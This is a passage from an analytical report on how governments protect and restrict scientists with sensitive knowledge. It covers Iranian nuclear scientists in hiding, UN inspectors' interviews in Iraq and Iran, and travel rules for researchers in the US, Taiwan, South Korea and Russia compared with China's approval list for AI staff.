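One of the dead, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, had also been publicly identified shortly before his death, when the US State Department sanctioned him in May and named the research group he led. A strike on 13 June killed his 17-year-old son. According to Airwars, Iranian state television later reported that a second strike had killed Sedighi Saber at his father-in-law's home in northern Iran, where he had moved.

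An unnamed Iranian official told The Telegraph that the government had since hidden the survivors in secure places in Tehran and northern cities. Ynetnews' *‘Dead men walking’* reported that most no longer lived at home or taught at universities, and that their families had moved with them. Iran International added that several agencies now guarded them, because some scientists no longer trusted the Revolutionary Guards unit that had previously done so alone. These accounts all repeat the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another. The Annapurna Express' *Iran sends its top nuclear scientists into hiding*, citing Firstpost, put the number in hiding at more than 15, a small part of the roughly 100 survivors Israel is said to have listed.

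Iran also executed Roozbeh Vadi, a former nuclear scientist it accused of giving Israel information that helped target his colleagues. The accusation may be true, but Iran had just suffered a humiliating intelligence failure and had strong reason to find someone to blame.

Governments may hide scientists to protect them from assassination as well as to prevent leaks. A government worried only about leaks can let a scientist teach, publish and appear in a staff directory, but one that expects an air strike has to hide the person's address, daily routine and perhaps job. This makes it hard for observers abroad to tell a professor in hiding from one who has joined a covert program. The danger also gives Iran an understandable reason to refuse international inspectors' requests to question its scientists, since attackers could use a list of experts to choose targets.

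How much the killings set back Iran's program is uncertain. The institute argued in its assessment that only a few people probably knew how all the parts of the secret work fitted together. But PBS's *Strike on Iran* quotes a Washington Post reporter whose sources said that Israel had targeted older scientists and that Iran had spent at least a decade training younger ones. Israeli experts told The Telegraph that each key scientist had a deputy. If so, outsiders may find the next generation harder to identify, because its members have had less time to become well known.

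### Whether travel bans keep secrets

Many secrets have left closed programs without a scientist travelling abroad, even though the cases of Pasechnik and Amiri make travel look dangerous. Western suspicion of the Soviet germ-weapons program grew out of an accident in Sverdlovsk. In early 1993 Vladimir Uglev, who had designed chemical weapons and lived in the closed town of Shikhany, went public about Russia's secret work on them. He relied on the immunity from prosecution he had as a local councillor.

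Iran lost secrets at home too. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, and according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, scientists or other workers inside the program helped get it in. Israeli agents later took Iran's nuclear archive out of the country, according to New Lines Magazine. The CIA also still recruits remotely. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the agency posted instructions in Farsi on X, Instagram and YouTube for Iranians who wanted to contact it safely.

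Neither these cases nor the defections show whether travel bans work. Most scientists in a secret program never go abroad, so most leaks could come from people at home even if travel were very risky. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 scientists travel and two of them leak, while 10,000 stay at home and eight of them leak. People who stayed at home account for four-fifths of the leaks, yet a traveller is 25 times as likely to leak. To judge a real ban, an analyst would need all four numbers, and no outsider has them for Biopreparat or Iran.

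The known cases are also a biased sample. A defector disappears from work, and his new hosts may eventually publicise what he told them. A scientist who accepts money at a conference and goes home to spy for 20 years may never appear in any history, so counting famous defections misses the most successful recruitments. It also misses the leaks that travel controls prevented, because no one records what a scientist would have revealed on a trip he was not allowed to take.

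Even if travellers did leak more often than others, that would not show that the trips caused the leaks, because someone who already wants to defect has a reason to seek a trip abroad. Pasechnik put off his visit for months, then telephoned to make sure he could still go. If Alibek had refused, Pasechnik might have kept quiet until he retired, or he might have left in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Alibek himself got out. In the second case, a ban would have delayed the disclosure by a few years, which can matter a great deal to a weapons program.

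Alibek wrote that nobody had defected from Biopreparat in the fifteen years before Pasechnik did. This is the best evidence that Soviet controls worked, but travel limits were only one of them. Most of the staff did not know what their work was for, so they could not have revealed its purpose abroad. The KGB watched the laboratories, and every secret activity had a cover story.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that travel controls make it harder for a foreign officer to meet a scientist alone and for the scientist to walk into a nearby embassy. They do much less to stop an insider who acts at home, and nothing to stop an air strike. When a state blocks a trip, it also loses whatever it hoped to gain from it. For example, Biopreparat could have kept Pasechnik in Leningrad, but it wanted to know about the French fermenters.

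## Inspectors who asked to question scientists in Iraq and Iran

International inspectors can openly ask a government to let them question its experts, whereas the CIA had to approach Iranian scientists in secret. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, the UN Security Council gave inspectors an unusually strong right to question scientists, but most of the scientists they asked never met them alone. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for years to speak to the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and, as far as is publicly known, never did. Governments that suspected Iraq took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, which turned out not to exist. Iran had secretly worked on a nuclear weapon.

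### Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors worked there until December 1998, then could not return for almost four years. On 8 November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent the IAEA back to look for nuclear work. A newer body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), covered the other weapons. Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier run the IAEA.

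The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the full text of Resolution 1441. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold the interviews, inside or outside Iraq, and could exclude Iraqi observers. They could also help interviewees and their families leave the country. Paragraph 7 entitled them to the names of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on Iraq's weapons programs.

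The clause was a response to experience in the 1990s. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Council that earlier interviews had produced much valuable information, but that the presence and interruptions of Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some interviewees.

The resolution doesn't say why it included relatives, but the obvious reason is that Saddam Hussein's government could punish those who stayed behind. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2002), a short commentary on a military news site, argued that the offer was too narrow for Iraq, where the authorities might also target a scientist's parents, aunts, uncles and cousins. StrategyPage is a weak source on its own, but Squassoni's *Iraq* (2003), a report for the US Congress, also found that many observers worried about retaliation. Some thought only interviews abroad would work, and others thought only permanent asylum would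 overcome the fear.

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspections, thought inspectors in the 1990s could quickly have accounted for Iraq's weapons if they had been able to offer scientists 100 green cards, which grant permanent US residence. A bill in the US Senate would have provided visas for Iraqi weapons scientists. Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* reports that some American officials went further and wanted inspectors to remove experts from Iraq by force if they refused to leave. Blix replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody."

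The clause bound Iraq's government, but it could not make an individual talk. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, acknowledged that his agency could not force anyone to give an interview, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation of the war. Iraq could therefore promise access and then say that each scientist had chosen to have an official present. The adopted resolution said that interviews "may" take place without Iraqi observers, whereas an earlier draft had said "shall". "Shall" might have protected the scientists a little, because nobody could have accused them of asking for privacy.

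### How many scientists agreed

By late January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and all of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring office. More people agreed to private interviews as war approached.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Agreed or held |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
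| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The final totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which took them from UNMOVIC's May 2003 report. Squassoni also counts 14 interviews, five in February and nine in March.

The IAEA did somewhat better at getting people to talk, but not at getting them to talk freely. ElBaradei told the Council in January that the agency's first three requests for private interviews had failed (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). By mid-February, according to the American state broadcaster VOA, four people had spoken without an Iraqi observer, but all of them taped the conversation. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) reports that the agency selected 17 people and interviewed them at places of its choice.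 Only two of them spoke both in private and without a tape.

Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA interviewed a serving Iraqi scientist abroad. On 7 March, Blix and ElBaradei told the Council that they would soon request such interviews. By then the IAEA had worked out where to hold them, whom to invite and how to guarantee asylum to anyone who wanted it, but the inspectors withdrew before they could use the plan. The agency did question three Iraqi exiles in other countries.

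The timing of the acceptances suggests that the government was deciding who would talk. On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews, but nobody did until just before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad on 8 February. Three people who had refused UNMOVIC then agreed, according to *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). Nobody else agreed until the end of the month. *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003) reports ten acceptances, seven of them in the previous week. Scientists deciding for themselves would probably not have changed their minds in groups, on dates that suited their government.

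This also limits what can be inferred from a scientist's acceptance, since someone who volunteers on instructions may be honest but may also have rehearsed. Blix nevertheless called the first three interviews informative and saw some value even in interviews with an official in the room.

### Names on the inspectors' list

When UNMOVIC asked for a list of people who had worked on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, Iraq supplied about 400 names. Blix compared this with the more than 3,500 names that inspectors had collected in the 1990s from interviews, documents and other sources. Iraq had left out people it had named in an earlier declaration, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Britain also gave the inspectors a database of about 6,000 names, but it contained little about anyone's weapons work after 1991.

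Iraq later supplied many more names, including those of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in the summer of 1991. They were potentially the most useful witnesses in the country, because Iraq claimed to have destroyed its remaining weapons that year without inspectors present and could not produce the documents to prove it. Blix pointed out that if officials could still list the people involved, they ought to have records of the quantities too. UNMOVIC also had the names of people involved in destroying anthrax, but left Iraq before it could question them.

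The IAEA's list was more complete. It recorded where 430 key technical staff now worked, and the agency judged that it included the great majority of the people who mattered. Inspectors used the list and interviews to trace the group that had developed Iraq's uranium-enrichment centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. Fewer than a third of its members remained at its successor company, and the core of the team had largely broken up. This was good evidence that Iraq had not restarted its centrifuge work, because a scattered team is harder to replace than a workshop is to hide.

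### Why scientists wanted a witness or a tape

Blix suggested in January that scientists might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would object to. This is the most likely explanation for many of the refusals. A scientist who met inspectors alone could not later prove what they had said. If the inspectors then raided a warehouse, the security services might blame the scientist, even if satellite images had led the inspectors there. An official who sat in on the interview could confirm that the scientist had been loyal.

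Recording an interview could inhibit a scientist almost as much as having an official in the room, because the scientist could later play the tape to anyone who asked. In another IAEA statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei told the Council in March that the people his inspectors interviewed had at first insisted on recording the conversation and keeping the tape. Reuters (2003) reported in early March that scientists were still making recordings a condition of their interviews. Even without an official or a tape recorder, an interview might not have been private. Iraqi officials had bugged inspectors' hotels and offices in the 1990s, and in 2003 the IAEA was still looking for ways to reassure people that nobody was listening.

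Going abroad was riskier still. On 5 February US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam had ordered officials to treat anyone who agreed to leave as a spy, according to *Powell at U.N.: Evidence Shows Saddam not Cooperating, Connected to al Qaeda*, a report by the US military news service DVIDS. He also said that a dozen experts were under house arrest and that scientists had been trained to resist interrogation. Aldouri (2003), Iraq's ambassador to the UN, dismissed the speech as fabrications and lies. Powell's sources were secret and much of the rest of his speech proved wrong, so these details are uncertain, although they fit what inspectors had seen of the government's methods in the 1990s.

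In January 2003 inspectors searched the home of a scientist named Hamza and took thousands of pages, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. He told reporters that an inspector had offered him a way to leave while an Iraqi official was out of the room for three minutes. According to his account in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the inspector asked whether he was "seeking an alternative" and suggested that he could take his diabetic wife abroad for treatment. He refused and called this "the methods of the mafia". His account may be accurate, but he also had good reason to denounce the offer loudly, because the authorities might have wondered how he had answered if they had heard about it from someone else.

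### What governments made of the refusals

Many officials expected private interviews to expose hidden weapons, so they took Iraq's resistance to the interviews as evidence that the weapons existed. According to the Iraq Inquiry, John Scarlett, chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised in January 2003 that interviews could "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story" and that Iraq was worried about this. In his speech, Powell listed the hiding and coaching of scientists, and a false death certificate for one of them, among the ways Iraq was obstructing inspectors (the United Nations). Squassoni observed that some people took obstruction of inspections as proof that Iraq was concealing something.

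Blix drew a more limited conclusion, saying that a long pattern of refusals "would be hard to interpret as anything other than intimidation". Intimidation was a reasonable inference, but a government can intimidate scientists whether or not it has weapons. In February he warned the Council not to assume that chemical agents existed just because Iraq had failed to account for them.

He was less cautious about the papers from Hamza's house, telling the Council in January that his staff could not help suspecting that Iraq was deliberately placing documents in private homes. ElBaradei thought Hamza's papers looked like one scientist's personal collection from the past 30 years. The IAEA later reported that the papers did not change its view of the laser program and contained no evidence of work after 1991.

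The United States and Britain invaded on 19 March. In June Blix hoped that "knowledgeable witnesses should no longer be inhibited", according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). The witnesses did talk, mostly to the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country and questioned captured officials and scientists. Duelfer, who had wanted the green cards, became its leader. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed the chemical weapons it had not declared to inspectors and ended its nuclear program. Searchers found only scattered shells from before the Gulf War.

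Outsiders could learn very little about weapons from the Iraqi scientists' reluctance to meet inspectors alone. If nine out of ten experts in a police state would refuse such a meeting whether or not their government was hiding weapons, counting refusals could not help an inspector tell whether it was. In Iraq the refusals hurt a government that was telling the truth on the main point. The people who had destroyed the weapons in 1991 could have supported the government's story, but their testimony was worth little while they were afraid of the government.

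General Amir al-Saadi, the Iraqi official who had negotiated the inspection arrangements with Blix and ElBaradei, surrendered to American troops in April 2003 and again said that Iraq had no such weapons. Hardly anyone had reason to believe him at the time, because he had represented a government that had lied to inspectors for years.

The refusals were only one part of the case for war, and witnesses who talked freely also misled intelligence services. An Iraqi engineer with the code name Curveball had told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks. He was living in Germany, out of Saddam's reach, and later admitted he had made it up. Powell used the story in his speech. UNMOVIC looked for the trucks and found only food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment.

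Some scientists who stayed silent were hiding something. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge program, buried parts and drawings in his Baghdad garden in 1991 and handed them to the Americans only after the invasion. Inspectors would have wanted to see them because they might have helped Iraq resume the work one day, but the program had stopped 12 years before the invasion. An inspector who correctly sensed that Obeidi was hiding something could still have been wrong about what it was.

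The IAEA came closest to the truth before the war. The United States suspected that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Agency experts examined design papers and purchase records, talked to the Iraqis involved, and concluded that the tubes were very probably for rockets. By 17 March the agency had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and it expected to be able to give credible assurance of this within two or three more months. It reached these findings with only two fully private interviews because it could check what people said against documents, samples and its knowledge of the old program.

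### What interviews and documents found in the 1990s

Iraq's earlier record explains why so few people trusted its denials in 2003. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering a weapons program that employed thousands of scientists. In September 1991 inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that revealed how large the program was. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days for refusing to give the documents up. By the end of 1992 the IAEA had destroyed, removed or disabled most of the facilities the program depended on.

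Interviews helped inspectors reconstruct how the programs worked and who had run them, and the inspectors got better at interviewing with practice. They still learned a great deal from people outside the government's control. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq had admitted making biological agents only the month before, after inspectors confronted it with evidence of imports it could not explain. After Kamel defected, Iraq also admitted loading the agents into weapons and handed over a huge quantity of documents. Kamel was later persuaded to return to Iraq, where Saddam's men killed him.

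Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 on his orders. *Newsweek* published this part of his testimony shortly before the invasion. Officials who cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons rarely mentioned this claim. His statement alone could not have proved this, since he had run the concealment himself, but it matched what Iraqi officials were saying and what the Iraq Survey Group later found.

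Scripted or frightened witnesses can make a dangerous program look harmless, as Iraqi witnesses did at first, or make an abandoned program look active. In the 1990s, inspectors got around this problem mainly by obtaining documents that the Iraqi government had not prepared for them.

### The IAEA's requests in Iran

The IAEA had much weaker rights in Iran. Under a 1974 safeguards agreement, Iran lets the agency check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors may examine nuclear material, facilities and records, and Iran has a general duty to cooperate, but the agreement gives inspectors no right to question a named scientist in private. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which set wider inspection rules, from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. The protocol gave inspectors access to more places, but not to particular people. In practice, they spoke to the scientists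 Iran agreed to produce.

The IAEA wanted to ask Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and an officer in the Revolutionary Guards, about the Physics Research Centre, a body with military links that he had once headed in Tehran. The Security Council sanctioned him in March 2007 in Resolution 1747, noting that Iran had refused the agency's request to interview him. Inspectors did meet another former head of the centre, a university professor, and asked about equipment the centre had helped to buy. In February 2008 the agency reported that the answers were not inconsistent with the civilian uses Iran had described, but this did not amount to confirming those uses.

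In June 2010 the Council strengthened the agency's legal position with Resolution 1929, which required Iran to provide access without delay to all the "sites, equipment, persons and documents" that the IAEA requested. This plainly covered Fakhrizadeh. But Resolution 1441 had also let inspectors choose where to hold interviews, exclude officials and take interviewees' relatives abroad, and Resolution 1929 did not. Nor was an army waiting to invade Iran. Iran regarded the Council's resolutions as illegal and did not produce him. The resolution lapsed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, and came back into force in September 2025, though Iran disputes this.

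Iran justified its refusal by saying that much of the evidence about weapons work was forged. According to diplomats, it also described Fakhrizadeh as a military man with no part in the nuclear program. In May 2015, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said he would not let foreigners question Iran's scientists, and he compared such questioning to interrogation.

The most serious reason for keeping scientists from inspectors was the risk of assassination. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012, Iran told the UN that he had recently met IAEA inspectors and suggested that the agency had leaked information about him, though no public evidence shows that it did. But the UN Security Council's sanctions list had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi in 2007. Abbasi narrowly survived a bombing in 2010, and Fakhrizadeh was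 shot dead near Tehran in November 2020.

Iran's refusal to let inspectors question Fakhrizadeh was on record by March 2007, almost three years before the series of killings began in January 2010, so the killings cannot explain why it first refused. Iran probably did not want him to answer questions about past weapons work. The killings later gave it a second, much more sympathetic reason, and his own death proved that the danger was real. The killings also reduced inspectors' access in general. Days after he died, Iran's parliament passed a law that led the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol.

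### What the agency concluded without Fakhrizadeh

The IAEA investigated Fakhrizadeh from a distance. In November 2011 it published a long account based on its own work, more than a thousand pages of documents, and information from over ten countries. The account described a structured program called the AMAD Plan, which Fakhrizadeh had led and Iran had halted in late 2003. Inspectors had also interviewed people outside Iran, including a foreign explosives expert who had worked in the country from about 1996 to 2002. He confirmed that he had been there, supposedly to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

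In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. The effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had "no credible indications" of such work after 2009. Its governing board then closed the investigation.

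Documents, samples and foreign witnesses were enough to establish that the program had existed, despite Iran's silence. Fakhrizadeh, who had kept many of the same experts together in later organisations, could have helped answer the remaining questions, such as why work had continued after 2003 and what he intended his team to do with its knowledge. The finding of "no credible indications" after 2009 is also weaker than a finding that nothing happened, because inspectors could not question the people who would have known.

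Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, which gave inspectors more information. They found uranium particles at places Iran had not declared, and in May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of these sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. By then Fakhrizadeh had been dead for more than four years, and the agency was still asking Iran where the uranium was.

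## Rules for sensitive researchers in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Russia

Many governments limit where people with sensitive knowledge may go and whom they may meet, with Iraq and Iran as extreme examples. Americans with security clearances must ask before taking a holiday abroad. Taiwan fines some engineers who visit China without permission, South Korea can look up when certain experts left the country, and Russia forbids some holders of secrets to leave. Unlike China's approval list, none of these rules singles out staff at private AI companies. Researchers in these countries can also usually read the rules, and often could have refused the jobs that made them subject to those rules.

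### American security clearances

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, sets out what foreign travel and contacts people must report if they have access to classified information or hold a sensitive government post. Many of them work for private companies. *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises contractors' security, reports more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 industrial facilities.

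The itinerary for a private trip must list airlines, foreign travelling companions and any planned meetings with foreigners. The agency can refuse the trip if the risk is unacceptable and the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or of classified information. The directive has no list of forbidden countries. People with security clearances do not have to report a casual chat with a foreign scientist in a public place, but they must report colleagues who seem unwilling to follow security rules or who have unexplained wealth.

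Someone who travels despite a refusal faces administrative action, which can include losing their clearance. Losing it can end a career in defence work. However, the directive gives border officers no role, so a person with a valid passport can still board the plane. It applies to people who currently have access or hold a sensitive post, and it sets no waiting period for those who leave.

The US government can also take the harsher step of revoking a passport. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's people abroad. Agee lost his passport because of what he was doing overseas, not simply because of what he knew.

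### Energy Department laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and do a great deal of open research, including on AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Official Travel* (2026), an order approved in August, governs work trips. Federal employees normally submit a request at least 30 days before departure. Most laboratory staff work for contractors, and the laboratory can approve their trips unless the department objects within five business days. Travellers also need clearance from the US embassy in the country they visit.

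The rules are stricter for five "countries of risk", which Berkeley Lab's *Countries of Risk* (2025) lists as China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus. If a trip to one of them involves a research area that the department has marked as restricted, a senior official must grant an exemption before anyone files the travel request. Counterintelligence officers can brief contractor staff, including those without a clearance, before a visit to a sensitive country and debrief them afterwards. They can do the same for a trip to a friendly country if the traveller will meet people from a sensitive one. University researchers whose only tie to the department is a grant are exempt from the order.

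Private travel is mostly unrestricted for laboratory staff without clearances. A Berkeley scientist can take a holiday in China without asking permission, and needs approval only to bring a laboratory laptop or tablet, according to Berkeley Lab's *New Requirement on Technology Use During Foreign Travel*. The department also tracks official passports, which employees return when they leave. American employees keep their personal passports, so this is far milder than the passport custody at DeepSeek.

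A separate order, 486.1A, bars department and laboratory employees from foreign governments' talent recruitment programs and restricts other ties to the governments of countries of risk. The department's inspector general found that compliance was uneven (DOE OIG, *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A*, 2025), so the laboratories may control their staff less closely than the written rules suggest.

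### Staff at American AI companies

An AI researcher in San Francisco without a security clearance does not need permission to fly to Beijing. If the researcher gets a clearance to work on a classified Pentagon contract, Directive 3 applies to every private trip abroad, including family holidays.

The main American changes of 2025 and 2026 concerned the vetting of AI staff and their access to models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed security agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships might include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum contains no travel rule. It also ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts who could assist the government. If those experts need clearances, more private researchers will come under Directive 3.

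Congress took a similar approach with defence contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it uses, covering insider threats among other risks. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the Pentagon must then build the framework into its rules for contractors that develop or host AI for it. The framework could conceivably include travel reporting.

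The US government has worried more about foreigners inside American companies than about Americans going abroad. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as an export to that person's home country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested a general bar on foreign employees' access to the most advanced models, but dropped it after companies objected.

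Such a bar would have excluded many leading researchers. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate cited in a Just Security article. The article proposes graduated vetting instead, modeled on an arms export rule under which companies check whether an employee regularly travels to certain countries. Under such a test, a Chinese engineer could still fly home to see relatives, but might lose access to sensitive work for doing so often. The test could therefore affect that engineer much as official advice not to travel would.

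### Taiwan's rule for trips to China

Taiwan's rule applies only to travel to mainland China. Since 28 April 2023, people who work with state-funded core technologies have needed government permission to visit or change planes there, Chung and Chin (2023) reported. The requirement applies to members of organisations that government agencies commission, subsidise or invest in above a certain level. It lasts until three years after the funding ends or the person leaves the post, according to the Taipei Times' *Amendments seek to curb China-backed infiltration*. Fines range from NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly US$300,000), the Taipei Times (2022) reported when lawmakers passed the measure.

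Taiwan's government publishes a list of the core technologies. The first version, in December 2023, had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security (Mao, Yu and Tien, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). By 13 February 2026 the list had grown to 42 items (Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026*, 2026). Mao, Yu and Tien do not name AI among the fields, but an engineer who designs AI chips with state money could well need permission. The rule does not cover a Taiwanese engineer whose company pays for its own research, however valuable the work is.

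Taiwan also requires political appointees, senior civil servants, and people who handle national security or confidential matters to get approval before traveling to mainland China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet body for relations with China, proposed extending this rule to all public servants and to trips to Hong Kong and Macau, as part of President Lai's plan to counter Chinese infiltration. A teacher or clerk with no access to secrets could then need permission, so Taiwan's controls may also be spreading beyond people with special knowledge.

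### What South Korea can learn about departures

South Korea's strategic industries law lets companies find out when their experts have left the country, but does not require the experts to ask permission first. Under Article 14 of the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), a company with a strategic technology can ask the industry ministry to designate the employees who handle it, and then request their immigration records. The ministry gets these from the justice minister, who must supply them unless there is a compelling reason not to.

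Under Article 14, the company can make this request if the expert consents, if there is serious concern that the technology will leak abroad, or in other cases set out by presidential decree. Any one of these grounds is enough, so an engineer who refuses consent cannot be sure that the records will stay private. KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022) instead reported that companies needed each engineer's consent to pass on their details and that looking up departures without it would break privacy law.

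Departure records could show an employer that a battery engineer went abroad three times in a month, but not whom the engineer met. The employer can do more through the engineer's contract, which may by law limit moves to an overseas competitor and require the engineer to give information about new jobs after retirement. Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Immigration Act* also allows South Korea to ban people facing criminal trial, among others, from leaving the country for up to six months, but being an expert in a strategic industry is not in itself a ground for a ban.

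South Korea's plan for a government roster of engineers was meant to protect companies, but it alarmed them. KED Global found that they treated lists of their best engineers as trade secrets and feared that competitors would get hold of the roster. Such a list would also be extremely useful to a foreign recruiter or intelligence service because it identifies the most important people. China's approval list presumably carries the same risk. The Korean ministry argued that companies had asked for the controls, and the country had recorded 453 technology leaks between 2018 and 2021.

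South Korea's law on strategic technologies probably doesn't cover most people who train AI models there. Shin & Kim's *Regulatory Comparison of Advanced, National Core, and Strategic Technologies* (2025) lists semiconductors, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence as strategic sectors, but not AI. The government normally publishes which technologies it designates as strategic, though the *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) lets it withhold a designation if publishing it would create a high risk of a leak.

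### Russia's bans on people with secrets

Russia's rules come closest to an outright ban. Its 1996 law on exit and entry lets the state stop citizens from leaving the country if they have had access to the two highest grades of state secrets and signed an employment contract that accepts the restriction. The restriction can last five years from the last time the person saw such information. A government commission can extend it to ten years in total if it finds the information is still secret. The restriction covers travel to every foreign country, whatever the reason.

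The law requires the authorities to tell the person the reason for the restriction and how long it will last. The person can complain to a commission, which has three months to reply, and then go to court. Since December 2023, anyone under such a ban has had to hand in their passport within five days of learning about it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the security services were also going beyond the legal ban by informally confiscating the passports of senior officials and state company executives to prevent defections. An AI researcher at a private Russian company would come under the formal ban only after working with secrets, for example on a military contract.

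In 2019 Russia's science ministry told its institutes to give five days' notice of scientists' meetings with foreigners, to have at least two Russian researchers present, and to submit a report afterwards. Scientists ridiculed the order, and a new minister withdrew it in February 2020.

Criminal law is probably a stronger deterrent. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or organisation against the country's security, punishable by up to eight years in prison. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three hypersonic flight specialists from one Siberian institute for treason. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had cleared the men's papers and conference talks after checking them for secrets. If so, official clearance did not protect them. After such arrests, Russian physicists may avoid foreigners even when no rule requires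 it.

### How China's controls compare

The comparison below uses China's approval list for AI specialists, because China's other rules are more similar to foreign rules. China's State Secrets Law, for instance, covers people with access to secrets, as the American and Russian rules do.

| Rule | Who needs permission or faces a ban | Did the person agree? | Destinations | How long it lasts | Published criteria | Appeal |
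|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI approval list | People whom officials judge critical, and some of their relatives | No report of consent | All foreign countries | Unknown | None | None known |
| US security clearance | People with classified access or a sensitive post | Yes, by accepting the post or clearance | All foreign countries | While they have the access or post | Yes | Against loss of the clearance; the directive provides none against a refused trip |
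| US Energy Department laboratories | Staff on work trips | Yes, by taking the job | All, with stricter rules for five countries | While employed | Partly: the order leaves the restricted topics to a separate document | A senior official can grant an exemption |
| Taiwan | People in state-funded core technology work | By joining or staying in the work | Mainland China | Three years after the work or funding ends | Yes, with a technology list | Under general administrative law |
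| South Korea | Nobody; the state can look up departures of designated experts | Not always necessary | No restriction | No end date in Article 14 | Mostly | No travel refusal to appeal |
| Russia | People who have seen highly classified secrets | Yes, in the employment contract | All foreign countries | Up to five years after last access, or ten with an extension | Yes | To a commission, then a court |

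Formally, a Russian engineer with access to secrets has better procedural protection than a Chinese engineer on the AI list, because the Russian's travel restriction is set out in a signed contract, has an end date and can be challenged in court. But the Russian may have to wait five years to travel, while the Chinese engineer may get permission to attend a conference next month.

Consent is also a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. A young physicist who wants to work on rockets in Russia has few employers to choose from, and Taiwanese engineers already on state-funded projects in April 2023 had joined before the travel rule took effect. An American who loses a clearance for taking a forbidden holiday may have to give up a whole field of work. Still, people who know about a restriction in advance can weigh it against the job, which Chinese AI engineers who joined a startup expecting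 an ordinary private career could not do.

### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, says that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own". Governments may limit this right by law when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. Human Rights Watch points out that a limit must also be proportionate and the least restrictive measure that would work, and believes China's vague national security clauses fail this test.

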